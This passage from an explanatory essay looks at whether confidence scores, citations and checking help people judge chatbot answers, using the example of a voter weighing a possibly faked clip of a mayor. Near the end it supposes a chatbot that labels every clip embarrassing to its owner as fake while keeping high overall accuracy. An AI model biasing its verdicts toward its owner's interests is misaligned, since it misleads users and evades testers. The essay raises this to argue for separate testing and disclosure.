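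Other results support this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither how confident people were in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice but made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing it was unsure didn't help them find the answer.

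The voter is in much the same position. If a chatbot tells her it is only 55% sure about the mayor's clip, looking at the clip again won't help much, because viewers are also poor at spotting recent fakes. A low score mainly gives her a reason to wait for the reporter.

### Sources that a user can open

A source helps more directly, because the voter can see for herself whether it supports the answer. Chatbots have often mentioned sources without providing them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges between people and chatbots, mostly from 2023 to 2025. In exchanges where the chatbot made a claim that a user could check, 31.9% of its answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. The saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw, so the real gap was probably smaller.

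Chatbots can cite much more when someone asks them to. When Suzgun and colleagues told chatbots to cite any sources they used, each gave a link in at least 84% of its answers. But the chatbots that cited most weren't reliably the most accurate, so users learn very little about accuracy by counting links. GPT-5 gave links in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% of the questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

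Many people respond to the mere presence of a citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants showed some discernment, trusting answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. But a random citation is easier to spot than a citation to a genuine report about the right person but the wrong event.

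Citations work better when they take the reader straight to the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the steps behind a chatbot's claim about a set of data. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. Appropriate reliance requires both effects, and none of the confidence displays produced both. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while displayed confidence had little bearing on whether people switched.

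Both tasks differ from judging a clip because people could already inspect the evidence. With the mayor's clip, a chatbot could link to the reporter's article, quote the sentence about the original file, and show the frame in which the wallpaper doesn't match. If it has only looked at the picture and has no such evidence, it should tell the user so she doesn't mistake a guess for a finding.

Changing how people use the answer may also help. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved reliance. It makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. The voter can do this without new software by writing down what she thinks of the clip, and why, before she uploads it. Chatbots that ask questions instead of giving answers are a less certain remedy. The MIT study of news headlines linked them to better unaided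 judgment later, but MIT News reports that they can slow people down at first.

None of these experiments tested whether confidence scores or citations help people judge a disputed recording. The newer ones concern cars, medicine, gardening or data. The review's evidence is also limited because 20 of its 22 experiments used laypeople and seven only simulated an AI.

### Who owns the advisor

According to Lee and See, people need to know a system's purpose, how it works, and how well it works in order to trust it appropriately. A chatbot's purpose depends partly on the company that owns it, and Goldman's list of things a novice should consider also includes an advisor's interests.

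The owner's decisions probably affect which evidence a chatbot uses. In the BBC news test, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Suzgun and colleagues think licensing and how far companies obey the BBC's restrictions on automated copying probably explain these differences as much as search quality does. The same could happen with the mayor's clip. If the local newspaper blocks a company's software, that company's chatbot may miss the reporter's findings or pick them up second-hand. The voter would see only an answer with links to other sources.

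These studies provide evidence about sources, but none tested whether a chatbot judges clips differently when they embarrass its owner. Such a bias could be serious yet barely affect the chatbot's overall accuracy. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 clips concern the owner, that half of those are genuine, and that the chatbot calls all 10 fake. If it judges 90% of the other clips correctly, its overall accuracy is 89.6%. On clips about the owner, its verdict has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't help distinguish genuine clips from fakes.

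Testers could find this only by examining such clips separately, so the owner shouldn't choose the test. Companies would also need to disclose which publishers they have agreements with and which publishers' material their chatbots can't access. In the meantime, checking with a rival company's chatbot is a better safeguard against an owner's interests than against ordinary mistakes, because both chatbots may mistake the same fake for a real recording, but their owners are unlikely to want to protect the same politician.

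### The cost of checking

Hardly anyone checks every answer, though that would be the simplest advice. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 14 said they always verified the answers and 39 said they never did. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to, though the records don't include what people looked up elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of statements in conversations of this kind contain something worth checking. If each check took 20 minutes, a person who received ten such answers a day would need more than three hours to check them.

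A check is worth making if it could change what someone does and the difference matters enough to justify the time. The voter has good reason to check the mayor's clip if it could decide her vote, and more reason if she is about to send it to 200 neighbours.

Well-calibrated confidence would help people find more mistakes with the same amount of checking. Suppose a chatbot makes 30 mistakes in 100 verdicts, and a voter has time to check half of them. If it reports the same confidence every time, she will find about 15 mistakes. If it reports 90% confidence on half its verdicts and 50% on the others, and is well calibrated, she can check only the doubtful half and find about 25. Better citations can help too. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested citations that readers could unfold step by step, from an excerpt to the evidence behind it. Readers using them corrected AI-written claims much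 better than with an ordinary tool for asking questions about papers, with about the same effort.

But much of this work only needs doing once. If 10,000 voters each spent 20 minutes on the mayor's clip, that would take more than 3,300 hours, and most of them would be studying the same compressed copy. A reporter working full time for three weeks would spend about 120 hours on it and could ask for the original. As long as someone still pays her to do this work, chatbots could then pass her findings on to everyone who asked, with a link to the article.
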